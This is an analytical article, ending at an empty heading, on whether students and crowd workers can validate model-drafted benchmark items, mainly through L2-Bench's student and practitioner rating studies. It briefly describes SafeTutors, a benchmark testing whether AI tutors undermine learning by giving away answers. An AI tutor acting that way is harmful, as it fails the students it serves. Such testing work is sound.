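# Non-expert raters and the validation of AI-generated content in specialist fields

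## What it means to validate a benchmark item, and who does it

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks or questions for testing AI systems, with a method of scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare systems and find their weaknesses, and policymakers and buyers read the scores. Many benchmarks contain questions with a single right answer, such as school arithmetic problems, which a program can mark against a key. Tasks in teaching, nursing or law seldom have a single right answer. A request for a lesson plan, for example, has many good answers, so somebody has to decide in advance what will count as good.

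A benchmark is made up of items, each of which is one task or question together with whatever scorers need to mark the answer. In specialist fields, an item usually includes a rubric, which is a scoring guide made up of separate requirements called criteria, and often a reference answer, which is an example of a good response. Writing all this by hand takes a long time, so some developers have a language model draft the items and then ask people to check the drafts. Practitioners, who do the work that the item is meant to represent, are the obvious people to ask, but they are scarce and their time is expensive. The checking may instead fall to students, or to crowd workers who do small paid tasks online. These non-experts lack the training or working experience that the item calls for.

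Developers call this checking validation. What it can establish depends on what they asked the raters and on who the raters were.

### One item and its parts

The benchmark L2-Bench measures how well AI systems support the teaching of English as a second language. Its developers had 39 postgraduate students rate an early version and 221 practitioners rate a later one. *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes how they create each item. Experts in language teaching write sample tasks and prompt templates, which a language model uses to draft new tasks, criteria and reference answers. Experts then revise the drafts, and a different expert approves the result.

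In one item, a learner writes that they read, write and understand English well but panic when they have to speak it, especially in front of other people. The learner asks why this happens. The task gives no further context. Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *L2-Bench*, print a rubric of seven criteria for it:

| Criterion | Points | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Explains why speaking anxiety occurs | +8 | This task only |
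| Provides strategies to manage it | +7 | This task only |
| Shows understanding and empathy | +7 | All tasks on helping learners with emotional difficulties |
| Raises awareness of self-efficacy (belief in one's ability to succeed) | +5 | Same |
| Develops self-regulated learning (planning and monitoring one's own study) | +4 | Same |
| Language suits the learner's level of English | +9 | Whole benchmark |
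| Response does not suit the learner's cultural sensitivities | −10 | Whole benchmark |

A scorer decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The item score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points, which is 40 here. Suppose an answer explains the panic, suggests ways to manage it, shows empathy and uses suitable language, but leaves out self-efficacy and self-regulated learning. It earns 8 + 7 + 7 + 9 = 31 points, or 77.5%. If it also includes advice that clashes with the learner's culture, the score falls to 21 out of 40, or 52.5%.

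The reference answer is a full reply to the learner, written to earn the maximum score on this rubric. L2-Bench uses an LLM judge, a language model that scores answers against a rubric, and the judge receives the reference answer along with each answer it marks. A mistake in the reference answer can therefore affect the scores of every system tested.

### The claims behind the word "valid"

Anyone who calls this item valid makes several claims at once. Any of them can be false while the others are true.

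1. The task is clear. A reader can tell what the learner wants and what a reply would have to do. This is less certain than it looks: 9 of the 40 points depend on the learner's level of English, and the only clue to it is the learner's own remark about reading and writing well.
2. The task is realistic. Learners do ask this, in something like these words.
3. The reference answer is correct. Its account of speaking anxiety agrees with what specialists know, and its advice would help.
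4. The rubric separates good answers from bad ones. It includes what matters, leaves out what does not, and gives each criterion a sensible weight. On its wording, the criterion about strategies gives 7 points to an answer that offers strategies, whether or not they work. A flawless reference answer would do nothing to repair that.
5. The set covers the field. This is a claim about the whole collection of items, and measurement specialists call it content validity.

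Coverage is easy to overlook because no single item shows it. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that finds the items relevant to a given use across more than 20 benchmark suites. Its examples of poor coverage include "poetry" benchmarks that may never test for haiku, and searches that return far fewer programming items for Go than for Python. Edgell and colleagues report that 71.1% of tasks in L2-Bench come from a teacher and 9.1% from a learner, and that pre-primary children feature in only 0.4%, by design. Whether those proportions are right depends on how languages are taught in practice, and a rater who sees one item at a time cannot judge whether the benchmark reflects that.

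The students in the L2-Bench pilot, a small early study meant to improve the materials, rated on a five-point scale whether each item's task represents an authentic scenario in language education and whether its criteria would distinguish good responses from poor ones. These two questions correspond to the claims about realism and about the rubric. Even perfect scores on both would not show that the reference answer is correct.

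### Validity, and how it differs from reliability

Educational and psychological testing has dealt with this problem for much longer than AI research has. Its main reference work is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations have published jointly since 1966, according to the *Testing Standards* page of one of them, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use, so a test in itself is neither valid nor invalid. For example, a mathematics test may be a sound basis for placing pupils in next year's course but a poor one for judging their teacher.

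The measurement theorists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane did much to shape this view. Messick held that validity belongs to the meaning of a score rather than to the test that produced it. Kane developed the argument-based account, in which the developer states the intended interpretation, sets out the claims it rests on, and gathers evidence for each. Strong evidence for one claim does not make up for missing evidence on another. Suppose a developer concludes from L2-Bench scores that one system supports language teachers better than another. That conclusion is justified only if the tasks are realistic, the criteria reward what good teaching requires, the judge applies them properly, and the items cover enough of the field. The scores must also not depend on factors unrelated to the quality of the support. If longer answers met more criteria merely by mentioning more things, the benchmark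 would partly measure length.

The same reasoning applies to ratings of the items. Suppose raters give the speaking-anxiety task an average of 4.5 out of 5 for authenticity. This rating is almost enough by itself to support the modest claim that these raters find the scenario believable. The more ambitious claim, that learners really do ask such things, also requires that the raters know what learners ask. That premise is plausible for experienced teachers, but it needs separate evidence for people who have never taught. This is a problem of rater mismatch, a difference between the people who rate and the people whose judgement the claim is about.

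Under the *Standards*, therefore, a developer whose validation rests on judges' opinions should report how it selected the judges, their qualifications and experience, the training and instructions they received, whether they worked independently, and how closely they agreed. The developer should also explain why these judges are suitable for this particular judgement. Different judges may suit different questions, so one group might check items for cultural sensitivity while another checks the reading level. These requirements were written for tests of people, and applying them to AI benchmarks is an extension. Council members who responded to a survey wanted a revision to address AI and machine learning, among other topics, according to *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* (2025).

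Reliability is a different property, the extent to which ratings would repeat with other raters or on another occasion. High agreement among raters cannot show that they are right. Suppose the reference answer recommends a remedy for speaking anxiety that sounds sensible but does not work. Twenty students might all approve it, and so might the next twenty. Their ratings would be highly reliable but would provide very little evidence that the advice is correct. Low reliability is also a problem, because a verdict that changes with the rater is poor evidence about the item.

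### Kinds of rater

The term "non-expert" covers very different people. A crowd worker may know nothing about the field, and the developer may know very little about the worker. A student of another field is practised at reading closely and weighing arguments but does not know the subject. A student of the field has learned its concepts and textbook answers. A trainee, such as a student teacher on placement, has also tried some of them under supervision. An experienced practitioner has done the work long enough to have seen plans fail. Samples usually mix these groups. Of the 39 postgraduates in the L2-Bench pilot, 4 were taking a master's degree in education and 8 had taught before.

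Expertise depends on the task, so this range is not a ranking of people. L2-Bench includes items on planning courses, giving feedback, writing tests and coaching other teachers, and Edgell and colleagues argue that no single role has the skill to validate all of them. A teacher who plans lessons every day may never have written a mark scheme with grade thresholds, while an examiner who has written dozens may not have taught teenagers for years. Of the 39 pilot students, 32 were international students with English as a second language. Some of them may be better than a teacher who grew up speaking English at judging whether a learner would describe panic in this way, but that experience does not help them decide whether self-regulated learning deserves 4 points.

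The point also holds for senior people. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a researcher spent twelve weeks inside a university team that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. The team's experts were experienced educators, but they struggled when asked to design evaluation criteria for the chatbot because they knew too little about AI.

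Approval by the right experts does not settle every claim either. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of five AI tools in an American hospital. None of the tools met the expectations raised by their accuracy, which had been measured against expert labels.

### Why non-experts do the checking, and how often

The time needed for rating explains much of the decision to use students. The pilot teams estimated that an average item took 10 to 20 minutes to rate. The plan for the practitioner study called for 1,300 items with five raters each, or 6,500 ratings, which would take roughly 1,100 to 2,200 hours at that pace. Edgell and colleagues put the whole study, including the scoring of some answers against the rubrics, at about 2,400 hours, most of it from volunteers. They needed feedback on the materials well before they could organise a study of that size,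 and they say they chose the students mainly for availability.

Expert validation faces obstacles besides money and time. In the case that Szymanski and colleagues observed, the experts worked at the same university and believed in the project, but they still had little time and tired of repetitive tasks. Some also worried that their knowledge would become training data. The developers found workarounds for collecting example conversations, generated more data when the experts could not supply enough, and divided the evaluation among the experts, themselves and an LLM judge. The study covers one team of three developers, so it is better evidence of how such compromises arise than of how common they are.

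In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 specialists review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 31.2% included items generated by a language model, 13.0% used human ratings to score at least some answers, and 53.4% offered evidence that they measure what their authors intend. These figures are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and the share of model-drafted items has probably grown since 2024.

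The percentages describe where items come from and how answers are scored. It is harder to establish how often non-experts check the items, partly because the field's guidance does not press developers to report it. In their checklist, Bean and colleagues tell developers to verify the quality and relevance of every item, especially generated ones, and to describe the demographics of any human raters. A developer could follow the advice on demographics by reporting age, gender and country without saying whether the raters had ever taught. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) come closer to the issue in *BetterBench*, where they assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria of good practice, including the involvement of domain experts in the design. But a benchmark can have experts on its design team and still use students to check its items, as L2-Bench did in its pilot.

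Users care about the difference. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against them, and those in product development and policy often found the scores inadequate for substantive decisions. The researchers propose feedback from domain experts as one remedy. A developer who has only student ratings cannot offer that yet but does have some evidence, and the remaining question is which of the five claims about an item a non-expert's rating bears on.

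## One benchmark rated first by students and then by practitioners

L2-Bench offers some evidence on this, because its developers put the same two rating questions to students in 2025 and to practitioners in March 2026. They wanted to improve the benchmark rather than compare the two groups, so they changed the items and procedures as well as the raters. The two rounds still show which of the students' results held up and which problems the student pilot missed.

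### How a model drafts the items

The developers first divided the work of language teaching into 12 competencies, such as planning a lesson, giving feedback and creating assessments. Each competency contains one to six narrower skills. Giving feedback includes finding a learner's errors and working out what caused them. For each skill, experts agreed on criteria that apply to every task involving it. For example, an answer earns 5 points if it estimates the likely causes of a learner's error.

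Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, then drafted the rest of each item from the experts' examples and prompt templates. Experts' revisions to a draft could lead to another round of generation. Edgell and colleagues worked in batches of at most 144 items so they could improve the templates after each batch and add approved items to the model's examples. They also settled the shared criteria before generating any task-specific ones. People who mark answers tend to change their minds about what a good answer needs, and the developers wanted to limit this.

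In this method, the same model drafts the task, the criteria and the reference answer, so one mistaken idea about teaching can affect all three. For example, if the drafts reflect a false belief that beginners learn best from long grammar explanations, a criterion may reward such explanations and the reference answer may supply one. A rater would need to know about teaching beginners to catch this error, because checking the answer against the criteria would not reveal it.

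### The student pilot

The careers team at the University of Birmingham helped the developers recruit students on taught master's degrees in the arts, humanities and social sciences. The developers offered the pilot as voluntary work experience, with a prize for the winning team. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the first version of the pilot paper by Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, reports that 48 students joined in eight teams of six and 9 dropped out, leaving 39 in teams of three to six. The developers had spread the former teachers across the teams, and seven of the eight teams included at least one.

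Each student received five hours of in-person training. Two two-hour sessions covered the purpose of the benchmark, the software, practice ratings and a discussion of standards. In the third week, each team had another hour for questions. The teams then worked through 325 items in random order. For each item, they had the task, the rubric, the reference answer and an answer from an older Claude model, and they rated the task's authenticity and the adequacy of the criteria from 1 to 5.

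The pilot produced 1,128 ratings out of a possible 2,632. The possible total is 329 ratings from each of eight teams, so it counts team ratings, not the separate opinions of 39 people. Every item received at least one rating out of a maximum of eight, and 77% received three or more.

Lack of time probably explains much of the missing data. The teams estimated that each item took 10 to 20 minutes, so rating the full set would take 54 to 108 hours. Each student had agreed to give two or three hours a week for six weeks, so a team of three had 36 to 54 hours in total, including training. The only team of three completed 15% of its ratings, while the most productive team, which had six members, completed 89%.

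As another explanation, Edgell and colleagues suggest that perhaps only students who felt qualified answered the more specialised items, in which case the remaining ratings would come from the better-informed students. Teams skipped 69% of the rating opportunities for items on evaluating a student's performance and 63% for items on supporting teachers' professional development, compared with 57% overall. But they also skipped 63% for items on running classroom activities, which is an ordinary part of teaching. The skip rates alone cannot show whether students skipped items because they felt unqualified or because they ran out of time.

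### What the students' ratings showed

The students gave the tasks an average of 4.24 out of 5 for authenticity. They gave the criteria a lower average, 3.93, and the difference was statistically significant. The criteria scored lowest on two central parts of language teaching, presenting new language (3.69) and giving feedback (3.77).

These averages depend on which teams supplied the most ratings. The most lenient team supplied 26% of them, and without it the averages would fall to 4.11 for authenticity and 3.78 for the criteria. The strictest team gave the criteria 3.27, more than a point below the most lenient team's 4.34. Two of its four members had taught before, the highest share in any team, but one team is far too little evidence that teaching experience made the students stricter. The two teams that placed highest in the prize competition were also stricter than the rest, giving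 the criteria an average of 3.50, against 4.03 from the other six.

The teams hardly agreed about which items had good criteria. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was −0.01. It was negative for eight of the 12 competencies and no higher than 0.10 for any of them. The lowest values were for creating assessments (−0.23) and professional development (−0.20). A low score from one team was therefore poor evidence that another team would find fault with the same criteria.

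Cronbach's alpha, however, was 0.95. It measures how consistently a set of items ranks the respondents, which here were the teams. Edgell and colleagues conclude that the items measure a common concept but that the teams applied different standards to it. However, consistently strict or lenient teams could produce the same result even if the items had no concept in common. The developers also filled gaps in the data with average ratings, which they acknowledge may have raised alpha. Within single competencies, alpha ranged from 0.84 for planning activities to −0.78 for tracking progress, for which the pilot had only nine items.

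The developers attribute the poor agreement mainly to their choice of raters. They say that students without professional experience applied their own ideas of what counts as good, and that ratings from practitioners would show whether this was the problem. They also point out that most ratings were 4s and 5s, and that even modest disagreement lowers Krippendorff's alpha when ratings cluster like this. *Beyond Accuracy* is dated 23 March 2026, eleven days after the practitioner study ended, but it treats that study as still to come, and its explanation rests on the student data alone.

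The teams also wrote reports, which contributed to changes in the benchmark. They pointed out that some of the framework's skills were oversimplified, some abilities cut across several competencies, and certain criteria were too abstract or depended heavily on context. The developers later built a system of 33 context factors, including class size, the learners' age and internet access, and Edgell and colleagues credit the pilot with showing the need for it. The number of criteria that apply to the whole benchmark rose from five to nine, and their weights now vary more with context. The developers also added a skill to the feedback competency, commenting on what a learner did well, although they were revising the framework through their own expert review at the same time.

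A written comment can be useful even when its author has no special authority, because an expert can check it in a way that isn't possible with a rating of 3. If a student points out that a criterion assumes every classroom has a projector, an expert can read the criterion and see whether the student is right.

### The practitioner study

The developers planned a much larger second study than they ran. Their design called for about 710 people and 2,389 hours of work. Each item would receive five ratings, and three people would score an answer to it against the rubric. Fewer people registered than planned, so the developers reduced the set from 1,300 items to 504 and aimed for an average of three ratings per item.

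The developers assigned items to 367 people, of whom 241 completed the study. They had planned for about 15% to drop out, but 34% did. They then removed 20 people whose speed or behaviour on the platform suggested careless or dishonest work. They applied a fixed rule to the clearest cases and otherwise considered professional background, so a borderline record counted less against an experienced specialist. The remaining 221 practitioners gave 1,447 ratings of 474 items, or about 6.5 ratings per person and 3.1 per item. Only 60% of items reached the target of three ratings. At the study's estimate of 15 to 25 minutes per item, these ratings would have taken roughly 360 to 600 hours, at most about a quarter of the planned time.

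The smaller study that took place may have been better than the planned one in one respect, which is that it relied more on classroom teachers. The plan allotted about seven hours each to 62 advanced learners of English and about one hour each to 60 classroom teachers, so learners would have contributed more than 400 hours and teachers about 60. In the study that took place, nearly two thirds of the practitioners were working as classroom teachers, although the plan might have placed some of them in other groups.

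The practitioners lived in 45 countries, though just over half were in the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain, Poland or Germany. About 85% had worked in education for ten years or more. Each completed a survey about their current and past work, which the developers used to match them with suitable competencies. This was an improvement on the pilot, in which every team received every kind of item. However, the training was lighter. Practitioners received slides and a 20-minute recording, then worked alone online.

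The practitioners first answered the same two questions as the students and gave higher ratings. Their ratings averaged 4.42 for authenticity and 4.18 for the criteria, above the developers' targets of 4.0 and 3.5. The averages for each of the 12 competencies also met or exceeded the targets. The targets were undemanding, since the students' averages had already met them.

Agreement was again weak. Edgell and colleagues report that Krippendorff's alpha did not show strong agreement on these ratings, but they do not give the figure. Cronbach's alpha was 0.53 for authenticity and 0.61 for the criteria, both below the 0.70 the developers had hoped for. Edgell and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to rater severity, which is a rater's stable tendency to give lower or higher ratings than others. It accounted for 27% of the variation in authenticity ratings and 33% in criteria ratings.

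The developers take the remaining variation as evidence that practitioners share some sense of quality despite their different standards. The analysis does not support this, because the remaining variation combines real differences between items with personal opinion and chance, and the statistical model does not separate them. The developers' conclusion that averages for whole competencies are more informative than ratings of single items is better supported.

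Their comparison of practitioners by experience showed no significant differences, but it is weak evidence about non-experts. Only eight practitioners reported two to five years' experience, against 189 in the most experienced group, so the study could easily have missed an effect of inexperience. Even those eight had worked in education, unlike most of the students.

### New questions about the reference answers

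The students had seen the reference answers but were not asked to rate them in the pilot. The practitioners had two further tasks that tested these answers directly.

In the first task, practitioners chose between two answers without knowing their sources. One was the reference answer, and the other came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than those that had drafted the pilot items. The developers expected practitioners to choose the reference answer about 70% of the time. Over 1,402 comparisons, they chose it 51.3% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The only competency with a significant preference was learners' social and emotional needs, where practitioners chose the reference answer 64% of the time. Since the developers tested 12 competencies separately, this result deserves some caution. For planning activities, practitioners chose the reference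 answer only 44.6% of the time.

The even split is evidence against treating the reference answers as clearly superior. The developers had experts revise them, yet practitioners on the whole did not prefer them to answers that a model produced without such revision. Both answers may still have been good, and practitioners who saw no difference had to choose one because the form had no option for a tie.

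In the second task, practitioners who could spend more time scored one of the two answers against the rubric, marking each criterion as pass or fail. They passed the reference answers on 80.9% of the criteria. The developers had written these answers to earn full marks and expected a figure close to 100%. On a seven-criterion rubric, a 19.1% failure rate means more than one failed criterion per answer on average.

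Several things could explain the shortfall. Edgell and colleagues attribute it to genuine ambiguity in judging teaching. Some reference answers may fail to do what their rubrics require. Some criteria may also be impossible to apply. For example, tasks in which the AI system acts as a conversation partner can include an 8-point criterion for responding in real time, which nobody can judge from a written reply. The students' version of the benchmark had the same criterion, yet they rated the criteria for conversation tasks 4.00 on average. People who are asked a general question about whether a rubric is adequate can easily miss a fault that becomes obvious when someone tries to use it.

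The study's design may also have lowered the figure. The platform labelled the answer being scored as the "AI response", even when it was the reference answer, so any prejudice against AI would have counted against the reference answers. The developers suspected such a prejudice and had planned to look for it. Prejudice is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the best-performing LLM judge also departed from the expected verdict on about 10% of the criteria when it scored reference answers.

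Practitioners gave the same pass/fail verdict 89.8% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.362. The two figures are compatible if most verdicts were passes. Two raters who each passed nine criteria in ten at random would agree 82% of the time. Edgell and colleagues emphasise the raw agreement and see it as evidence of a shared idea of competent performance. But the low alpha suggests that practitioners agreed mostly on the many easy passes and much less on which criteria an answer failed, which is what a benchmark needs to detect.

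The developers also used the verdicts to choose an LLM judge. They compared several models with the practitioners' majority verdict and selected Claude Sonnet 4.6. They report its chance-corrected agreement with the practitioners as 0.746 in the main text and 0.719 in an appendix. Both figures are well above 0.362, but this does not make the judge more reliable than a practitioner. A majority verdict removes much of the disagreement between individuals, so it is easier to match, as the developers point out.

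Knight and Edgell (2026) announced the first scores for AI systems in July, in *Which LLM do you think is best for language learning?*. The best of the nine systems scored 85.5%, while practitioners gave the reference answers 80.9%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first comes from the LLM judge and gives more weight to important criteria. Still, they give little support to the claim that the reference answers set a standard well above the systems tested.

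A week later, *How capable is AI in language education?* (Edgell, Pattis and Knight, 2026) released the 1,000 tasks to the public. It described the dataset as validated by more than 200 experienced educators and its reference answers as "gold-standard". Practitioners had rated fewer than half of the tasks, and only about 300 tasks had three or more ratings. The developers argue that the results extend to the rest because the same process produced every item. This is a fair argument about the average quality of the tasks, but it doesn't establish the quality of any particular task that no practitioner has seen. The "gold-standard" label is harder to defend, because practitioners chose the reference answer only about half the time.

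### Comparing the two studies

| | Student pilot (2025) | Practitioner study (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 39 students in 8 teams | 221 practitioners working alone |
| Experience | 8 had taught | About 85% had ten or more years in education |
| Training | Five hours in person | Slides and a 20-minute recording |
| Items rated | 325 | 474 |
| Ratings | 1,128 | 1,447 |
| Items with three or more ratings | 77% | 60% |
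| Authenticity, out of 5 | 4.24 | 4.42 |
| Adequacy of criteria, out of 5 | 3.93 | 4.18 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, five-point ratings | −0.01 (criteria) | Not strong; no figure given |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.95 (criteria) | 0.53 (authenticity), 0.61 (criteria) |
| Krippendorff's alpha, pass/fail verdicts | Not asked | 0.362 |
| Chose the reference answer over a model's | Not asked | 51.3% |
| Criteria passed by reference answers | Not asked | 80.9% |

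The students' ratings broadly matched the practitioners'. Both groups gave favourable ratings and found the tasks more convincing than the criteria. But the pilot's scores gave no indication that practitioners would mark the reference answers as failing nearly a fifth of the criteria, or that they would be just as happy with a model's answer. These findings were the most awkward for the benchmark, and they came from questions the developers had not asked the students. Students might have found the same problems if asked, but the pilot did not test this.

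Agreement was also weak among the practitioners, which undermines the developers' explanation after the pilot that the students disagreed because they were inexperienced. If inexperience were the whole cause, people with ten or more years in education should have agreed much better. Inexperience may still have made the students' disagreement worse. The practitioners' alpha of 0.362 is higher than the students' −0.01, but the practitioners judged whether a particular answer met a particular criterion, which is probably easier to agree on than whether a whole rubric is adequate, the question the students judged.

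The developers explained disagreement between raters differently in the two studies. After the pilot, they blamed it mainly on the students' lack of professional experience. In the practitioner study, they treated it as a sign that good teaching is complex and that practitioners follow different approaches. Knight (2026), in *How can we decide whether an AI tool or system is effective*, applies this second explanation to the students too, taking their disagreement to show "how complex these teaching decisions really are". Both explanations are plausible, and so is a third, that some of the criteria are vague. The choice between them should not depend on who the raters were.

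The criteria score rose by 0.25 points between the student ratings and the practitioner ratings in 2026, but no analysis can separate the possible causes. The developers revised the benchmark after the pilot, so the higher ratings may reflect better items, more generous raters or both. The students saw answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the practitioners saw answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have influenced how adequate the criteria seemed. The students worked in teams on every kind of item, while the practitioners worked alone on items that matched their background. The developers also removed suspect raters from the practitioner study.

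The developers also did not match the two sets of ratings item by item. Two groups can give the same average while objecting to entirely different items. A developer who wants to use students as a first filter needs to know whether they mark down the items that practitioners would reject, and the published averages cannot show this.

The two groups also overlapped. Eight of the students had taught, and the practitioners included an unreported number of advanced learners, who may never have taught. Counting these learners as practitioners blurs the contrast with the students. Two people apparently took part in both studies, though they could hardly have changed the averages. The acknowledgements in the L2-Bench paper list two contributors from the University of Birmingham among the practitioners, and the same two names appear to be among the winners and runners-up of the student challenge.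 A direct test of rater mismatch would need two clearly separate groups rating the same version of the same items, with the same instructions.

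## Which questions about an item non-experts can answer

The L2-Bench students answered two questions, whether the tasks were realistic and whether the criteria were adequate, and both require some knowledge of language teaching. The rating form had no questions about whether the wording was clear or whether the parts of an item fitted together, which any careful reader could have judged.

The table below lists nine claims a developer might want checked. The choice of rater for each is a judgement based on the studies in this section, not a published standard.

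| Claim | Knowledge needed | Best-placed rater | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording and format are clear | Fluent reading | Any careful reader, or a learner if the text is for learners | A reader who misunderstands the item has found the fault |
| The parts do not contradict each other | Close reading | A student of any field | All the evidence is in the item |
| The answer agrees with a supplied source | Reading, plus the field's vocabulary | A student of the field | The source supplies the facts but not always the meaning of terms |
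| The difficulty suits learners | What learners can do | Learners, by trying the task | Results are better evidence than predictions |
| The scenario is realistic | What people in that position ask | Someone who has been in that position | Outsiders can judge only whether it sounds believable |
| The content is correct | The subject and its evidence | A practitioner or subject specialist | A well-written error can look right to anyone else |
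| The rubric is complete | What good work requires and what its users need | Practitioners and users together | Each group leaves out things the other includes |
| An omission matters | What happens in practice without the missing part | A practitioner | The text does not show the consequences |
| The advice is safe | How and to whom it could do harm | A practitioner who handles such cases | The danger may depend on a fact that the task never mentions |

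### Faults that are visible in the item

To check the first three claims, a rater needs the item and at most one other document. For example, a law student could notice as easily as a teacher that the speaking-anxiety item hardly mentions the learner's level of English, although one of its criteria depends on that level. To find such gaps, a developer can ask raters to list the facts each criterion relies on and mark where the task supplies them.

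Non-experts can check an answer about a subject they do not know if they are given a source to compare it with. For example, someone who has never heard of a language examination can compare a reference answer's description of its levels with the official handbook. A match shows only that the answer agrees with the handbook, which may be out of date. Non-experts may also misunderstand technical terms. Some theories of language teaching distinguish acquiring a language from learning it, and a reader who takes the two words as synonyms will pass an answer that confuses them. A student of the field is therefore a safer choice for this task than a student of another field.

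### How health researchers divide the work

Health researchers have worked out in some detail whom to ask about content validity. They often use questionnaires in which patients describe their health, such as how tired they feel. *COSMIN methodology for evaluating the content validity of patient-reported outcome measures* (Terwee, Prinsen and colleagues, 2018) sets standards for checking these questionnaires, based on a four-round survey of 159 specialists from 21 countries. The researchers adopted a standard when at least 67% of the panel agreed, although a steering committee made some final changes.

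The standards divide content validity into three parts. Relevance means the questions belong to the thing being measured and suit the people who will answer them. Comprehensiveness means no key aspect is missing. Comprehensibility means patients understand the questions as the developers intended. Researchers should ask patients about all three, but professionals only about relevance and comprehensiveness. Some panel members wanted professionals to judge comprehensibility too. The steering committee dropped the proposal after trying out the standards, because it held that patients should judge whether the questions make sense. The committee also stopped calling the professionals "experts", since it regards patients as the primary experts on these questionnaires.

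The right method also depends on the question. Terwee and colleagues accept a survey for relevance and comprehensiveness if people rate each item separately. For comprehensibility, they prefer interviews and class a study that uses only a survey as doubtful. A survey can miss misunderstandings because someone who has misread a question may sincerely rate it as clear. Benchmark developers could therefore ask raters to explain a task in their own words.

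In L2-Bench, the closest equivalent to the patient is the person who would actually send the request, usually a teacher and only occasionally a learner. The pilot students who spoke English as a second language therefore had relevant experience for the learners' tasks, but few of them had done the work that most of the benchmark represents.

Researchers have since adapted the standards to scales that professionals use. *Content validity of the Chinese version of the PRAP scale* (2026) examines a rating scale that health professionals administer, and its researchers put questions about all three parts to both professionals and caregivers. *Content validity of mobility measures in arthrogryposis multiplex congenita* (2025) extends the same principles to measures that clinicians complete for a condition that causes stiff joints from birth. Its researchers consulted both clinicians and people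 with the condition. In both cases, the researchers chose judges according to who uses the scale and whom it describes.

### Different questions for different raters

Some benchmark developers already divide the checking this way. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether AI tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry undermine learning, for instance by giving away an answer that the student should work out. Its developers used prompts to turn questions from existing datasets into student messages that invite this kind of harm. Three groups checked samples of the messages. The table gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance.

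| Raters | Question | Kappa | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 undergraduates with at least two years of the subject | Is the message scientifically sound, realistic and focused on one idea? | 0.82 | 93.4% |
| 3 doctoral students with at least two years of teaching | Does it really invite the type of harm assigned to it? | 0.74 | 87.1% |
| 24 crowd workers with a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | The same question in plainer language | 0.69 | 84.7% |

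Hazra and colleagues attribute the falling agreement to both harder questions and less specialised raters. The two effects cannot be separated, because the undergraduates and doctoral students answered different questions. The comparison between doctoral students and crowd workers is closer, but the crowd workers had simpler definitions and a different set of possible answers. The 0.74 also rests on less data than it seems to, since one doctoral student per subject did the labelling and a second person checked only 30% of the sample. Raters in all three groups had to match the developers' labels at least 80% of the time in a trial round to take part, which will have raised agreement by excluding anyone who understood the task differently.

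After discussion and rulings by a senior researcher, 91.3% of the messages had consistent labels. This does not show how often the crowd workers' labels would have matched the doctoral students' without that help. A developer who hopes to replace doctoral students with crowd workers needs that figure more than either group's kappa.

Two of the published examples also show how much knowledge it can take to judge realism. In one, the student gives Newton's second law as F = ma² instead of F = ma, and the message is labelled "valid" because the misconception is plausible. In the other, the student states that the integral of sin(x) is cos(x), omitting the minus sign, and the message is labelled "invalid" because the premise is false. Both messages contain a mistake, so a rater has to know what mistakes students make to decide which one is believable and which one spoils the item. A calculus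 teacher might well have accepted the second message too.

### Rubrics, omissions and safety

Noticing what a rubric lacks is harder than judging what it contains. In *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) studied this by having people write criteria from scratch. They recruited five dietitians and five mathematics teachers, along with lay users who had consulted a dietitian or had help from a tutor. Each person and a language model wrote criteria for three requests to an AI system, first from each request alone and then after reading three answers to it.

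The experts' criteria were much more specific. For a request about healthier breakfast cereals, one dietitian wanted products with less than 20% of the recommended daily amount of added sugar and at least 10% of the recommended amounts of fibre and protein. A lay user asked for foods high in fibre. For a mathematics problem about two speeds, a teacher wanted the answer to explain why the speeds are added together, while lay users asked for more general features, such as a list of the known and unknown values.

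Lay users also contributed criteria that the experts missed. They asked for price comparisons, short answers, clear headings and a summary in plain language. Those who had worked with tutors wanted diagrams, which no teacher mentioned, and put more emphasis on pointing out the student's mistakes. A rubric written only by practitioners could therefore give full marks to an answer that its reader finds hard to use. The study was small and its analysis qualitative, so it is better evidence of what each group tends to notice than of how often they notice it.

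The request about Crohn's disease, a bowel disease, shows why lay raters are a poor check on safety. The dietitians' criteria said that the answer should steer the person away from high-fibre foods, lactose and processed foods. Lay users asked only that the recommended foods not cause flare-ups, a sensible criterion that a rater can't apply without knowing which foods cause them. A rater who had learned from the cereal request that fibre is healthy might approve an answer that recommends high-fibre foods. One dietitian also wanted the AI system to ask about medicines and supplements. The request may not mention any, so a rater who doesn't know that the question matters is unlikely to notice that it's missing.

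The language model's criteria were the most general, and they often repeated key words from the request. This is a problem for benchmarks that use model-drafted rubrics. If the model leaves out a requirement that only a specialist would think of, a non-expert checking the rubric is likely to overlook it too.

According to Terwee and colleagues, patients who are asked what is missing from a questionnaire will typically name something, but it may be a variation on a topic already covered or part of another subject. Non-experts can still suggest additions to a rubric if a practitioner decides which ones matter.

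### When students mark like teachers

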